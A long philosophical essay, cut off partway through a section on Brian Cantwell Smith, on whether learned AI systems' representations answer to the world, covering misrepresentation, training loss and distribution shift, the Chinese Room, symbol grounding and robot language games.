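# Whether learned AI systems answer to the world or only to their training data

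## What it means for a representation to answer to the world

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from text. Other networks learn from photographs or from a robot's own movements. Researchers routinely describe the internal states of these networks as representations, meaning that a pattern of numbers inside the network stands for something outside it, such as a city or a cup on a table.

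Philosophers have long asked what makes one thing represent another, and what makes a representation wrong. Systems that learn from data raise a further difficulty, because they learn from past examples but act in the present. For example, someone may have moved a cup since the data was collected. A system is accountable to circumstances if its current situation corrects its representations, including where that situation differs from its training data. Researchers disagree about whether any learned AI system meets this condition, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a few older concepts.

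### A map and a closed road

Suppose a ten-year-old street map of a small town has a line labelled "Mill Lane" running from the market square to the station. Last spring the council built a wall across the lane at the station end, so a visitor who follows the map today ends up at the wall.

The line on the map is a representation because it stands for something other than itself. Its reference is the thing it stands for, the actual lane with its new wall. Its content is what it presents as being the case, that Mill Lane runs through from the square to the station. That content has been false since the spring, so the map misrepresents the lane. Any theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, as Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation*. The line still refers to the lane despite the error. If the wall had stopped the line from being about Mill Lane, the map could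 not be wrong about the lane.

A representation can also have content that doesn't refer to anything. A map may show a bypass that the council planned but never built. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, discusses the name "Zeus", which has content but doesn't pick anything out. Two expressions can also refer to the same things but differ in content. Speaks takes an example of this from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The animals with hearts are the same animals as those with kidneys, but saying that Dolly the sheep has a heart is different from saying that she has kidneys.

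If a local historian uses the old map to learn how the town looked ten years ago, the line is correct for her purpose, even though the map hasn't changed.

### Borrowed meaning

The historian and the visitor use the map differently, and whether it is correct depends on what each uses it for. Philosophers call the map's aboutness derived, because its line is about Mill Lane as a result of people with thoughts about Mill Lane drawing and reading it. Speaks defines original aboutness as aboutness that does not have to be explained by the aboutness of something else. Thoughts are the usual candidate for original aboutness.

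Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate borrowed meaning with a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a physical state that its owners take to mean a genuine quarter has arrived. A Panamanian quarter-balboa triggers the same state, because American mints struck those coins from US quarter stock between 1966 and 1984. In the United States, accepting the balboa is a mistake. If the machine is moved to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, accepting a US quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so only the intentions of the people around it determine which of its states are errors.

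Dennett and Haugeland find it persuasive to generalise from the vending machine to every artifact, but add that "it is not really an argument". For example, a computer that answers typed questions from a stored encyclopedia is still a tool with no goals of its own. John Searle's Chinese Room and Stevan Harnad's argument about learning a language from a dictionary raise related worries. Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to deny that even human mental states have original meaning. If they are right, people and machines differ less sharply than they seem to, but we still have to explain why a given state is about one thing and not another. A representation's referential grounding is whatever connects it to its object without help from an outside interpreter.

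If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be false. Martínez illustrates this problem with a toy theory that, he says, nobody has held. A state caused by red walls, and also by white walls under a hidden red bulb, would mean "red wall, or white wall under a red bulb", and so would be true in both cases. Landau and Keren (2026) raise the same problem in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, where a horse in poor light sets off the state that dogs normally set off. They ask why that state represents dogs and not dogs-or-dim-horses. Engineers can usually ignore the problem, because in machine learning a representation is any internal encoding that helps a model do its job, which is a useful sense of the word. The problem matters when somebody infers what a state represents from a correlation. Landau and Keren criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, which holds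 that large networks become alike internally because they all approximate a single underlying reality. They reply that a measured likeness between two networks does not determine what the states of either one represent.

Correlation is also not enough for representation. The rings in a tree stump correlate with the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them, and Martínez concludes that they represent nothing to the tree. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore require that a state carry information about some feature of the environment and that the system use that information in a way that suits the feature. To account for error, most naturalistic theories add that the state must have a function. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but their function is to pump, so a heart that thumps without pumping has malfunctioned. Likewise, a state misrepresents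 when it occurs in the absence of what it has the function of detecting. Evolution can give states such functions, and on many accounts so can learning, by selecting a state for what it contributes to success at a task.

If learning supplies the function, a great deal depends on what learning selects for.

### What training can penalise

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that training adjusts. In a language model, the input is text that a program has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In the transformer, the dominant design, a mechanism called attention also mixes information from other tokens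 into each vector. This lets a model link "it" to "class" in Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy".

After the last layer the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text and computes a loss, a single number for how badly the network did:

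L = −Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The sum runs over all positions in the training text, and p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token at each position. A probability of 1 adds nothing to L. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts each weight w in the direction that lowers the loss, by the rule w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w measures how the loss responds to a small change in w, and η is a small step size. This cycle repeats over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words.

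Suppose the sentence "The quickest way to the station is Mill Lane" appears in dozens of old guidebooks in the training text, and no document mentions the wall that blocks the road. Each time the sentence appears, a network that gives "Mill" a probability of 0.9 at the right point adds 0.1 to the loss. A network that gives "Mill" 0.01 and the canal path a higher probability adds 4.6, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to make "Mill" more probable. This kind of training penalises a prediction only for failing to match the data, whether or not the road is blocked.

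This is easy to overstate, because the lane did shape the data when people walked down it and then wrote guidebooks. After next-token prediction, developers also usually train the model on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, partly for honesty. A ranker who knows about the wall can rank the old directions lower. But her ranking then becomes training data too, and it won't help the model when the council closes another road.

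A network trained to predict tokens may also do other things. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it does nothing else the redescription fallacy, which confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. The formula for L determines what training can penalise, but leaves open what kinds of internal state a network may have developed while keeping L low.

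Current facts can also reach a model through its input. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but the input changes. If a user types "Mill Lane is closed", the next prediction depends partly on those words, so the answer can change even though the weights haven't. One has to test whether the notice outweighs all the guidebooks in the training data.

### Old cases and new ones

The training distribution is the statistical pattern of cases from which a system learned: which inputs turn up, how often, and with which right answers. Write P_train for that pattern and P_new for the pattern the system now meets. Let f(x) be the system's answer to an input x, let y be the right answer, and let ℓ measure how bad the mistake is. Then there are two expected errors to consider:

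E_train = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over cases drawn from P_train

E_new = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over cases drawn from P_new

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of cases a system was trained on and the distribution of cases it meets later. When developers test a system on examples held back from training, they estimate its average error on the training distribution, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A good score doesn't show how large the error will be on the new distribution.

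In an invented example, a route-planning network trained on records of trips around a town fails on 1 trip in 100, and 5 trips in 100 go down Mill Lane. If a wall then blocks the lane, every Mill Lane route fails, and the expected error rises to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 percent. For a taxi driver who works the station run and takes the lane on 60 trips in 100, the expected error is about 60 percent.

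In the taxi driver's case, both the mix of requests and the right answers to some of them have changed. A change in the mix alone need not harm a network that learned every route properly, although the more careful sceptics whom Millière and Buckner discuss doubt that language models are reliable far from well-covered cases. A change in the right answers is worse, because a fixed f returns the same route for an identical request, and that route cannot be right both before and after the wall. Better learning from the old records would not help. Either the input x has to include news of the wall, or f has to change.

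### Four questions

It helps to divide the problem into four questions. This division is provisional, and none of the authors above divides the problem in quite this way.

- Content: does the system have states that the world can make true or false?
- Tracking: do those states change when the world changes?
- Correction: when a state and the world disagree, does the system treat the mismatch as its own error and repair it?
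- Mattering: does the mismatch matter to the system itself?

The old map has content, but only because its makers and readers give it meaning. It does not track anything, since it stays the same whatever the council builds. The questions of whether it corrects its errors and whether they matter to it therefore do not arise.

A thermostat answers to the world better than a vending machine does. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to credit thermostats with beliefs. His test is whether the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and the ascription is useful when it helps people predict or repair the machine. One could object that the thermostat's content is borrowed from people, as the vending machine's is, but its sensor still responds as the room warms and cools. If a nearby lamp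 heats the sensor to 23 degrees in a room at 17, however, the heating stays off. The thermostat can adjust the room's temperature, but it cannot correct its own reading or detect that the reading is wrong.

Suppose a careful traveller with a train to catch follows the map and reaches the wall. She may have taken a wrong turning, the wall may belong to some other street, or the map may be out of date. She checks the street sign, decides that the map is out of date, marks the error on it and goes round by the canal. She has correctly identified the source of the error and corrected the map, and the error mattered to her because it nearly made her miss her train. But an error can matter to someone who fails to correct it. Another traveller, just as anxious about the train, might insist that the map is right and walk round the block again. Correction can also happen without the error mattering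 to whatever corrects it, as when a navigation service deletes Mill Lane after phone data shows that enough people have turned back at the wall.

On some theories the answers are linked. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, takes maps as a model for internal representation and describes a toy car that steers by a groove cut to the shape of its track. If the groove is the wrong shape, the car crashes. He does not think being able to misrepresent is enough, and also requires that the system have some way of detecting that its representation is false. A system cannot compare its map with the terrain directly, but it can register that an action has failed, and Gładziejewski, following the psychologist Mark Bickhard, treats such failure as the sign of error. A crash shows that something was wrong but not what, which is why the traveller had to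 look at the street sign.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, goes further and bases content on correction. On his view, a representation is about whatever the system reliably tends to track better over time as it learns from failed predictions. A person's concept of an apple is about apples, even though she sometimes applies it to wax fruit. Buckner allows for simpler kinds of content in simpler creatures, but a system that never learned from its failed predictions could not have content of this kind. A theory that bases content on past selection does not require such learning, because a state could have acquired its function in training and kept it after all learning had stopped. So two people may agree on every fact about how a network corrects itself and still disagree about whether its states have content. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith requires more than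 correction. He reserves the word "judgment" for thought committed to the world, which he distinguishes from mere "reckoning".

The four questions are separate from the question of consciousness. A fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank but feels nothing, and Speaks is right that any link between aboutness and mentality is a substantive claim that can't be settled by definition. The question of mattering comes closest to consciousness, but a bacterium that fails to find food dies, so it has something at stake in a plain sense, and whether it feels anything is a further question. Some philosophers ground content in consciousness, and one might also hold that nothing can matter to a thing without feelings, but both positions need an argument. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Accepting that doesn't settle whether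 a model that reads the notice about Mill Lane will stop sending people to the wall.

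## Symbols, sensors and robots, 1980 to 2008

For the first few decades of AI research, a programmer who wanted a program to give directions to the station would usually have typed in the knowledge by hand instead of having the program learn it from guidebooks. The programmer would have entered one symbol for Mill Lane, another for the station, and rules for joining streets into routes. Researchers call this approach symbolic AI. According to *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015), two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, conjectured in 1976 that a physical system can produce human-like intelligent action just by processing symbols. Critics asked what the symbols meant and to whom.

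### Handling symbols by shape

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them. The rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, combine tokens into longer strings and turn some strings into others, based only on the tokens' shapes. People can also interpret the whole system consistently, so that tokens stand for objects and strings describe states of affairs. A thermostat is not a symbol system because, although somebody can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", no string of tokens inside it states that rule.

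Because a route-planning program distinguishes its symbols only by their shape, a programmer could replace MILL-LANE with G0047 everywhere in it, and the program would find the same routes. The original name helps only the programmer.

Programmers also decided what the symbols stood for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. Winograd's code linked "red", "block" and "move" to simulated objects and actions, and it included axioms, such as that no two blocks can be in the same place. The blocks existed only in the computer, so nothing outside it could show that SHRDLU was wrong about them.

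Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, operated in real rooms. Its operators could tell it to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. It perceived its surroundings, built a model of them, interpreted the sentence in terms of the model, and made and carried out a plan. But Steels (2008) points out in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* that its designers had worked out beforehand how the robot should apply the words "big" and "pyramid", and had programmed in the result.

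Programs of this kind tended to fail abruptly. Harnad describes scene-understanding programs that answer several questions sensibly, then turn out not to have been given the fact that a telephone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. The programmer hadn't thought of that case, and Harnad suspects that such omissions are endless. Learning from data replaces the programmer's list with a much longer one, but the longer list can also omit cases, such as a closed road.

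### The Chinese Room

The best-known attack on the whole approach is Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things, but not to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program can answer, as a person would, that he did not eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story, because it has a stored outline of what happens in restaurants.

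Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters by shape and handing certain characters back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions. They call the characters he returns answers, and the English rules the program. With practice he gets so quick that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

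Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for a system to acquire meaning.
2. A computer only manipulates symbols by their form.
3. Therefore, a computer will not acquire meaning.

The thought experiment is meant to support the first premise. The man runs the program correctly and gets the answers right, yet the Chinese word for "hamburger" means nothing to him, so understanding must take more than running the program. The second premise is true of a computer only if we ignore everything about it except the program it runs. Any actual computer also has physical properties, and may have a camera attached. Searle accepts this. He thinks people are machines, and that an artificial machine could think if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. He denies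 only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program, which is a narrower conclusion than the third line above suggests.

Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

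This answer is weaker than it looks, because something inside a man can have a property that the man lacks. His heart may weigh 300 grams, for example, but he does not. Müller agrees with many earlier critics that the system's lack of understanding doesn't follow from the man's. Searle's better reply is that the only ground for crediting the system with understanding is its good answers, and whether good answers are enough is what is in dispute. He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand things too. Müller concludes that the argument leaves us to explain how a whole system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not, which seems fair.

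Critics at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle observes that this concedes that symbol manipulation isn't everything, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. He also thinks the robot body adds no understanding. If the man were inside the robot, some of the Chinese characters he received would come from the camera and some of those he handed back would drive the motors, but he would know neither fact and would go on matching shapes.

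The causal chain still holds despite the man's ignorance. If somebody swaps the hamburger in front of the robot for a salad, the camera sends different characters, the man looks up different rules, and the robot behaves differently. The robot can therefore track what is on the table, which Schank's program could not do, whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. Searle would want more than tracking, as would anyone who shares his starting point. When McCarthy credits thermostats with beliefs, Searle replies, without argument, that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

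The disagreement is partly about whether it matters what a thinking thing is made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle aims to refute functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. He compares aboutness to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular biochemistry. Steels replies that photosynthesis can happen in many materials. He also gives the example of money, which kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the lira overnight. If Searle is right about the biochemistry, we can't learn anything about meaning from experiments with robots. But he doesn't say which causal powers of the brain produce meaning, so the robot builders had little reason to stop.

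### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, a narrower question than Searle's. He asked how the interpretation of a symbol system could be intrinsic to the system instead of depending, as it had so far, on the people who read the symbols. He illustrated the problem with someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters.

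Harnad thinks this is difficult but possible for an adult who already speaks another language. Codebreakers manage something similar because they have a first language and know a good deal about the world. He thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language, and he adds in a note that access to the whole of Chinese literature would make no difference.

Defenders of symbolic AI, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, typically replied that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thinks that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. Anyone who plans to finish the symbol system first and attach a camera later underestimates how hard it is to pick out the things the symbols refer to.

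### Horse, stripes, zebra

Harnad's own proposal builds up from the senses. A system that looks at horses first forms iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors. It can judge how alike two animals look by laying one copy over another, without knowing what either animal is. Icons don't work for naming things, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, leaving no clear boundary between horses and mules.

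The system therefore also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from things it might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features. The network receives icons and feedback about their correct names, and adjusts its weights until it can sort the horses from the mules and donkeys in its sample. The system then reliably responds to horses with "horse". Harnad doesn't think this response means anything yet, any more than a camera image does. It becomes a symbol when the system can combine it with other names into descriptions.

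Suppose the system has learned to detect stripes in the same way. Somebody now tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes:

zebra(x) = horse(x) and stripes(x)

Here x is an object in view, and each term on the right is true when the corresponding detector responds. A system that has never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognise one on first sight. "Zebra" gets its meaning from other symbols, as in the dictionary, but those symbols lead to detectors, so the search through definitions ends.

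The example depends on a horse detector that ignores the animal's coat. Suppose the training sample contained plain brown horses and patched cows. The network might come to rely on a plain coat to tell them apart. A zebra would then trigger the stripes detector but not the horse detector, and the system would fail to recognise it. Harnad allows for this when he writes that the learned features resolve confusions "provisionally", given the alternatives the system has met so far. Grounding of this kind connects a symbol to the world through the training distribution, so the connection may fail where the world differs from that distribution.

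Harnad also proposes a test. The system must satisfy the definition of a symbol system and be able to discriminate, identify and describe all the objects and states of affairs its symbols refer to. A machine that matched the full range of human abilities, with its body as well as in conversation, would pass what he calls the Total Turing Test. He admits that even passing this test would not guarantee that anything means something to the machine subjectively.

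### Robots without maps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a robot needs much of a symbolic model. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", as Steels reports it, he argued that robots often act better in real time without one. A conventional robot might contain a rule to move back and turn away when it detects an obstacle. Brooks's alternative was to link the sensors directly to the motors. The more infrared light an obstacle reflects into the robot's right-hand sensor, the slower its left motor turns, so the robot veers left, away from the obstacle. Unlike Shakey, which planned from a stored model of the room, this robot responds to the room itself from moment to moment.

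A robot like this can't follow an out-of-date map, because it doesn't have one. It can respond only to what its sensors are picking up now. It would steer away from the new wall across Mill Lane once it got there, but nobody could warn it in advance so that it took the canal path instead. It also has no state that could be false about a lane on the other side of town. Brian Cantwell Smith does not think that coupling a machine to its surroundings is enough for judgment.

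Steels sees no need to choose between the two kinds of robot. Language and expert problem-solving call for symbols, but steering round a table leg may not. He used Brooks's approach to program his own robots to walk, track objects and avoid obstacles, then looked for a way for them to develop their own symbols.

### A game of colours

According to Steels, Searle was right about one thing, that Shakey's meanings had come from its programmers. Machine learning had only partly changed this, because people still chose the examples and supplied the words. So with a group of graduate students in Brussels and Paris, he designed experiments in which robots had to develop both categories and words for themselves. The group began with cameras on movable mounts, went on to Sony's dog-like AIBO, and later used the QRIO, a humanoid robot 60 centimetres tall. In the colour guessing game the robots start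 without any colour categories or any words. One round goes like this:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it. A random choice makes one of them the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker picks one sample as the topic, say a red one lying beside a green one and a blue one.
3. The speaker searches for a category that covers the topic and none of the other samples. Each category is a region of colours around a prototype. If no region singles out the topic, the speaker adds a new prototype and adjusts its boundaries in later rounds.
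4. The speaker looks up its word for that category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, for example "wabado".
5. The hearer looks up the word, applies its own category for that word to the samples, and points to the one that fits. If the word is new, the hearer has to guess its meaning from the feedback after the round has failed.
6. The round succeeds if the hearer has pointed to the topic. Success raises the score of the link between the word and the category and lowers the scores of competing links. Failure lowers the score of the link that the robots used.

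The robots keep similar scores for the categories themselves. A word that succeeds gets more use, and so succeeds more often. Steels reports that 20 agents settled on a shared vocabulary this way and came close to total success. Without coordinated words and categories, they would have succeeded only by chance. (The researchers often loaded different agents into the same robot bodies.) The agents' colour categories also grew more alike, although they never became identical. The categories varied much more when agents practised telling colours apart without talking about them.

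The agents' categories depended on what was on the table. If the researchers put out only shades of blue, the agents developed finer distinctions among blues, without having been told which colours to expect. Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem was solved, because the agents had generated their own meanings, tied them to the world through their cameras and agreed on words for them.

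### Where the standard of success comes from

Three years before Steels made his claim, Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* had proposed a strict standard for such claims, the zero semantical commitment condition. A system may not start with any meaning installed, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply meaning from outside. The system may have sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, provided none of these is itself a source of meaning.

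Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight proposals, and all eight failed. They rejected Harnad's because of its neural network. If people train the network on labelled pictures, they have already decided which animals are horses. If it learns without labels, somebody still has to build in biases towards certain features and check afterwards whether its groupings make sense. Ron Sun's proposal relied on a system that learned by trial and error from rewards. They rejected it because the programmer had chosen the task and decided what counted as success.

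Steels's robots were not among the eight, but one can put them to the same test. Nobody gave the robots the word "wabado" or the category it names, but the designers wrote the game's script, made pointing count as an answer, and decided which outcomes would raise a score. Taddeo and Floridi treated a programmer's choice of goals and rewards as imported meaning in Sun's case, so they would have to fail Steels as well. Müller raises this objection against Steels directly, arguing that the designers define communicative success from outside, so one may ask who it is a success for.

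But Müller also argues that nothing could meet the condition. Using a symbol correctly or incorrectly requires some standard of success, so the system needs goals. If the goals are innate, the system breaks the first part of the condition, and if somebody supplies them, it breaks the second. *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2007) proposes a solution based on an agent's interactions with its environment. As Müller describes it, a simple machine with no goal follows a wall, and the internal states that go with its actions serve as its first meanings. Müller compares this machine, which can't do better or worse without a goal, to a sunflower turning towards the sun.

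Müller seems to be right about this. Animals inherit their goals from evolution, so a baby born with hunger and pain would fail the condition too. If a baby can fail it and still go on to mean things, failing it doesn't show that Steels's robots mean nothing.

The condition still helps distinguish what the robots developed from what the designers supplied. The robots' words and colour categories arose from their dealings with the samples and with each other, while the designers set the standard of success. Even so, the robots differ from Dennett and Haugeland's soft-drink machine, which stayed the same inside when its owners' intentions changed. A robot that fails a round registers the failure and adjusts its own words and categories, so it corrects itself in a limited way. This does not settle whether the failure matters to the robot. Müller mentions Ezequiel Di Paolo's complaint that such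 systems have no desires and no precarious life to lose, which could be true even if Steels is right about everything else.

Not everyone agreed that the problem was solved. Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted that researchers had dealt with some aspects of it, but thought the most work was still needed on the move from signs for particular things to relations among symbols, such as from "horse" and "stripes" to "zebra". The colour game doesn't include this move, though Steels reports related experiments on spatial language and grammar. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* offers the harsher assessment that none of the many proposed solutions really seems to solve the problem of aboutness.

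### Sensing and acting

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025), Harnad still argues that words need grounding in the body, which means that a system must be able to sense the things its words refer to and act on them. His 1990 paper set motor skills aside in a footnote, but he now calls the motor side critical. He says direct grounding takes trial and error with corrective feedback, until the learner can do the right thing with the right kind of thing. A mushroom gatherer, for instance, has to learn which mushrooms to leave alone.

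Only some words need to be grounded directly. Harnad cites research on dictionaries and reports that as few as 1,000 words may be enough to define all the others. A learner who has grounded those words can pick up the rest from definitions, as with "zebra". Harnad thinks that language models haven't grounded even the first 1,000, and that they cheat by finding patterns in text written by people who have. But he accepts that a person can learn a new word from a language model's definition, because only the learner needs to have grounded the words in it.

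Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking a word to a sensory state only links one representation to another. If it is puzzling how the word "horse" can be about horses, it should be just as puzzling how a pattern in a visual system can be. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network would connect the word "horse" with the look of a horse, the sound of hooves and the movements of a rider. Yet it would learn about horses only from recordings of people's encounters with them, just as a language model learns about them only from people's writing. They conclude that a rich supply of sensory states doesn't by itself connect a word to its object.

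The objection works well against any theory on which sensory states are enough, but Harnad's theory requires more. In 1990 he held that the link between a sensory representation and its object is purely causal and comes from a history of interactions, so no further representation has to interpret it. This avoids an endless chain of representations, but it leaves open whether a state caused by both dogs and dimly lit horses is about dogs.

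His 2025 account is more useful here because it includes correction. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse and tries to ride it will soon have reason to reconsider. The imagined network gets feedback only on whether it predicted the recording, never on whether it acted correctly with an animal. On this reading, a body is valuable because acting on things can reveal a learner's mistakes about them.

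Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a causal link is not enough. They also require a history of learning or selection that gives the state a function, but they don't think this history has to involve a body. They defend that view for language models against critics who compare them to an octopus that picks up English by tapping an undersea telegraph cable. If they are right, a system without sensors or limbs could still ground its words, provided its training gave its states the right function.

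## Smith's demand for judgment, 1996 to 2026

Brian Cantwell Smith, who died in 2025, took his doctorate at MIT, spent fifteen years at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center and later held a chair in AI at the University of Toronto. He argued that picking out objects is itself an achievement. Most people who argued about symbol grounding asked how a word such as "horse" comes to be about horses, and Smith thought this question took for granted a world already divided into horses and other things. He also argued that computers, however capable, do not understand what their representations are about.

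### Finding objects in the world

A camera pointed at a cup on a table produces a grid of numbers. Nothing in the grid marks where the cup ends and the table begins, yet a person looking at the same scene sees a cup on a table. In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Smith calls this registration, which means finding the world intelligible as objects, properties and relations. *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (Toribio 1999) quotes some of Smith's explanations of the word, including "make sense of as" and "carve the world into". Registration doesn't always produce objects. Someone who notices that it is raining has registered something about the weather without picking out a thing that rains.

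Smith thinks there is one world and that it resists some ways of dividing it into objects, so people don't simply make objects up. But he denies that the world comes already divided in a single correct way. Physics describes fields and forces at particular places and times, and in his view it doesn't settle which stretch of matter counts as one chair. That also depends on the people who sit on chairs, sell them and move them. Ross (2023), in *A flexible, sloppy blob?*, describes Smith's objects as constructions that help a system find its way around a world that was there before them.

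The practical lesson for AI researchers is to avoid what Smith calls inscription errors. A designer makes one by building her own categories into a program and then treating them as the program's discoveries. Toribio's example is AM, Douglas Lenat's program for doing mathematics. It seemed very successful, but Lenat later conceded that much of its success came from the mathematics already implicit in LISP, the language he wrote it in. Ross gives the example of face recognition. A network might work out its own concept of a face from patterns of colour and shadow, but if the designers have built the category in, only the user has a concept of a face.

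### The middle distance

Representing an object also requires some distance from it. Smith explains why with an invented plant, the super-sunflower. Ordinary sunflowers are popularly believed to turn with the sun and stop when it goes behind a tree. Super-sunflowers keep turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute while the sun is hidden. If a redwood blocks the light for 40 minutes, the plant turns 10 degrees in the shade and faces roughly the right way when the sun comes out.

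Sunlight moves the ordinary sunflower much as heat bends the metal strip in a thermostat, so there is little reason to say that the plant represents anything. The super-sunflower stays coordinated with the sun even when sunlight is no longer acting on it. Smith regards this as a forerunner of meaning, although he doesn't think the plant has genuine thoughts about the sun.

In *The middle distance* (Drossbucket, 2019), the blogger Lucy Keer highlights another of Smith's examples, this one from computing. A computer stores a 32-bit word containing 19 ones, along with a six-bit check code, 010011, which is 19 in binary. If a cosmic ray flips one bit of the word, the count becomes 18 or 20 and no longer matches the code. This works only because the code stays the same when the word is damaged. If the code changed with the word, the two would always agree and nobody could detect the damage. A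 code that drifted at random would be useless too. The code has to be between rigid attachment to the word and irrelevance to it, which Smith calls the middle distance.

The old street map is likewise separate from what it represents. The council could build a wall across Mill Lane without altering any copy of the map, which is why the map can now be wrong. Toribio explains that for Smith this separation is the source of error, since nothing guarantees that the representing side will keep matching what it represents. It also makes the representing side alone responsible for maintaining the match, so the super-sunflower has to keep up with the sun.

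Smith imagines two worlds that would not allow this. One is made entirely of interlocking gears, where nothing can move without moving everything else, so nothing could lose contact with anything. In the other, particles drift through a void and never interact, so nothing could be coordinated with anything else. The actual world has some slack, which Smith calls flex or slop, so people can play loud jazz in Helsinki without disturbing Trappist monks in Montana.

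A third example, the file cache, bears more directly on systems that learn. A cache is a copy of data that a computer keeps close at hand to save time. It has to resemble the original, but a computer that consulted the original every time would save no time. A language model with fixed weights is rather like a cache that nobody has refreshed since training. All representation involves being out of contact with the world, so this isn't a defect in itself, but it becomes a problem if the system has no way to regain contact.

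Smith's theory becomes harder to follow once he moves beyond these simple cases. He says that a subject must not only make up for its separation from an object but also somehow use that separation to hold the object steady as an object. Keer writes on Drossbucket that Smith runs out of concrete examples at this point. One of her readers suggests the case of someone who sees fish in a stream, goes away for a rod and a net, asks a friend to heat the pan, and comes back. The plan makes sense only if there are fish that stay in the stream while nobody is looking at them.

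Toribio objects that Smith breaks his own rule. Smith demands that a theory take no category for granted, including the division between subject and object. Yet he begins with two regions of the world, one of which will become the subject and the other the object, so he seems to have assumed the division under new names. Ross complains that the metaphysics is of very little use. He takes its message to AI researchers to be that they should not commit a system in advance to a fixed set of objects, and he thinks the theory has no further use once they follow this advice.

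Both objections seem right about Smith's larger ambition, but neither affects the check code. One can accept that representations must be able to disconnect from the world, and must then reconnect with it, without deriving subjects and objects from an undivided flux. Toribio also complains that the book does not properly explain how such unstable objects become stable enough to reason about, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to build something.

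### Islands and the sea floor

*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies these ideas to the history of the field. Smith calls symbolic AI the first wave. Its designers assumed that the world consists of separate objects with definite properties, so that one symbol could stand for each. Hauser's review of the book describes the kind of program that might recommend boiling an infected kidney to treat it. Boiling does kill bacteria, but the program lacked the fact that it also harms the patient. Programmers could add that fact, but doing so would only lengthen the program's list of facts. In Smith's terms, the program handled symbols for the way its programmers had registered a kidney and had never registered one itself.

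Smith thinks a program can't start from objects, because finding objects in the world is part of what intelligence has to do.

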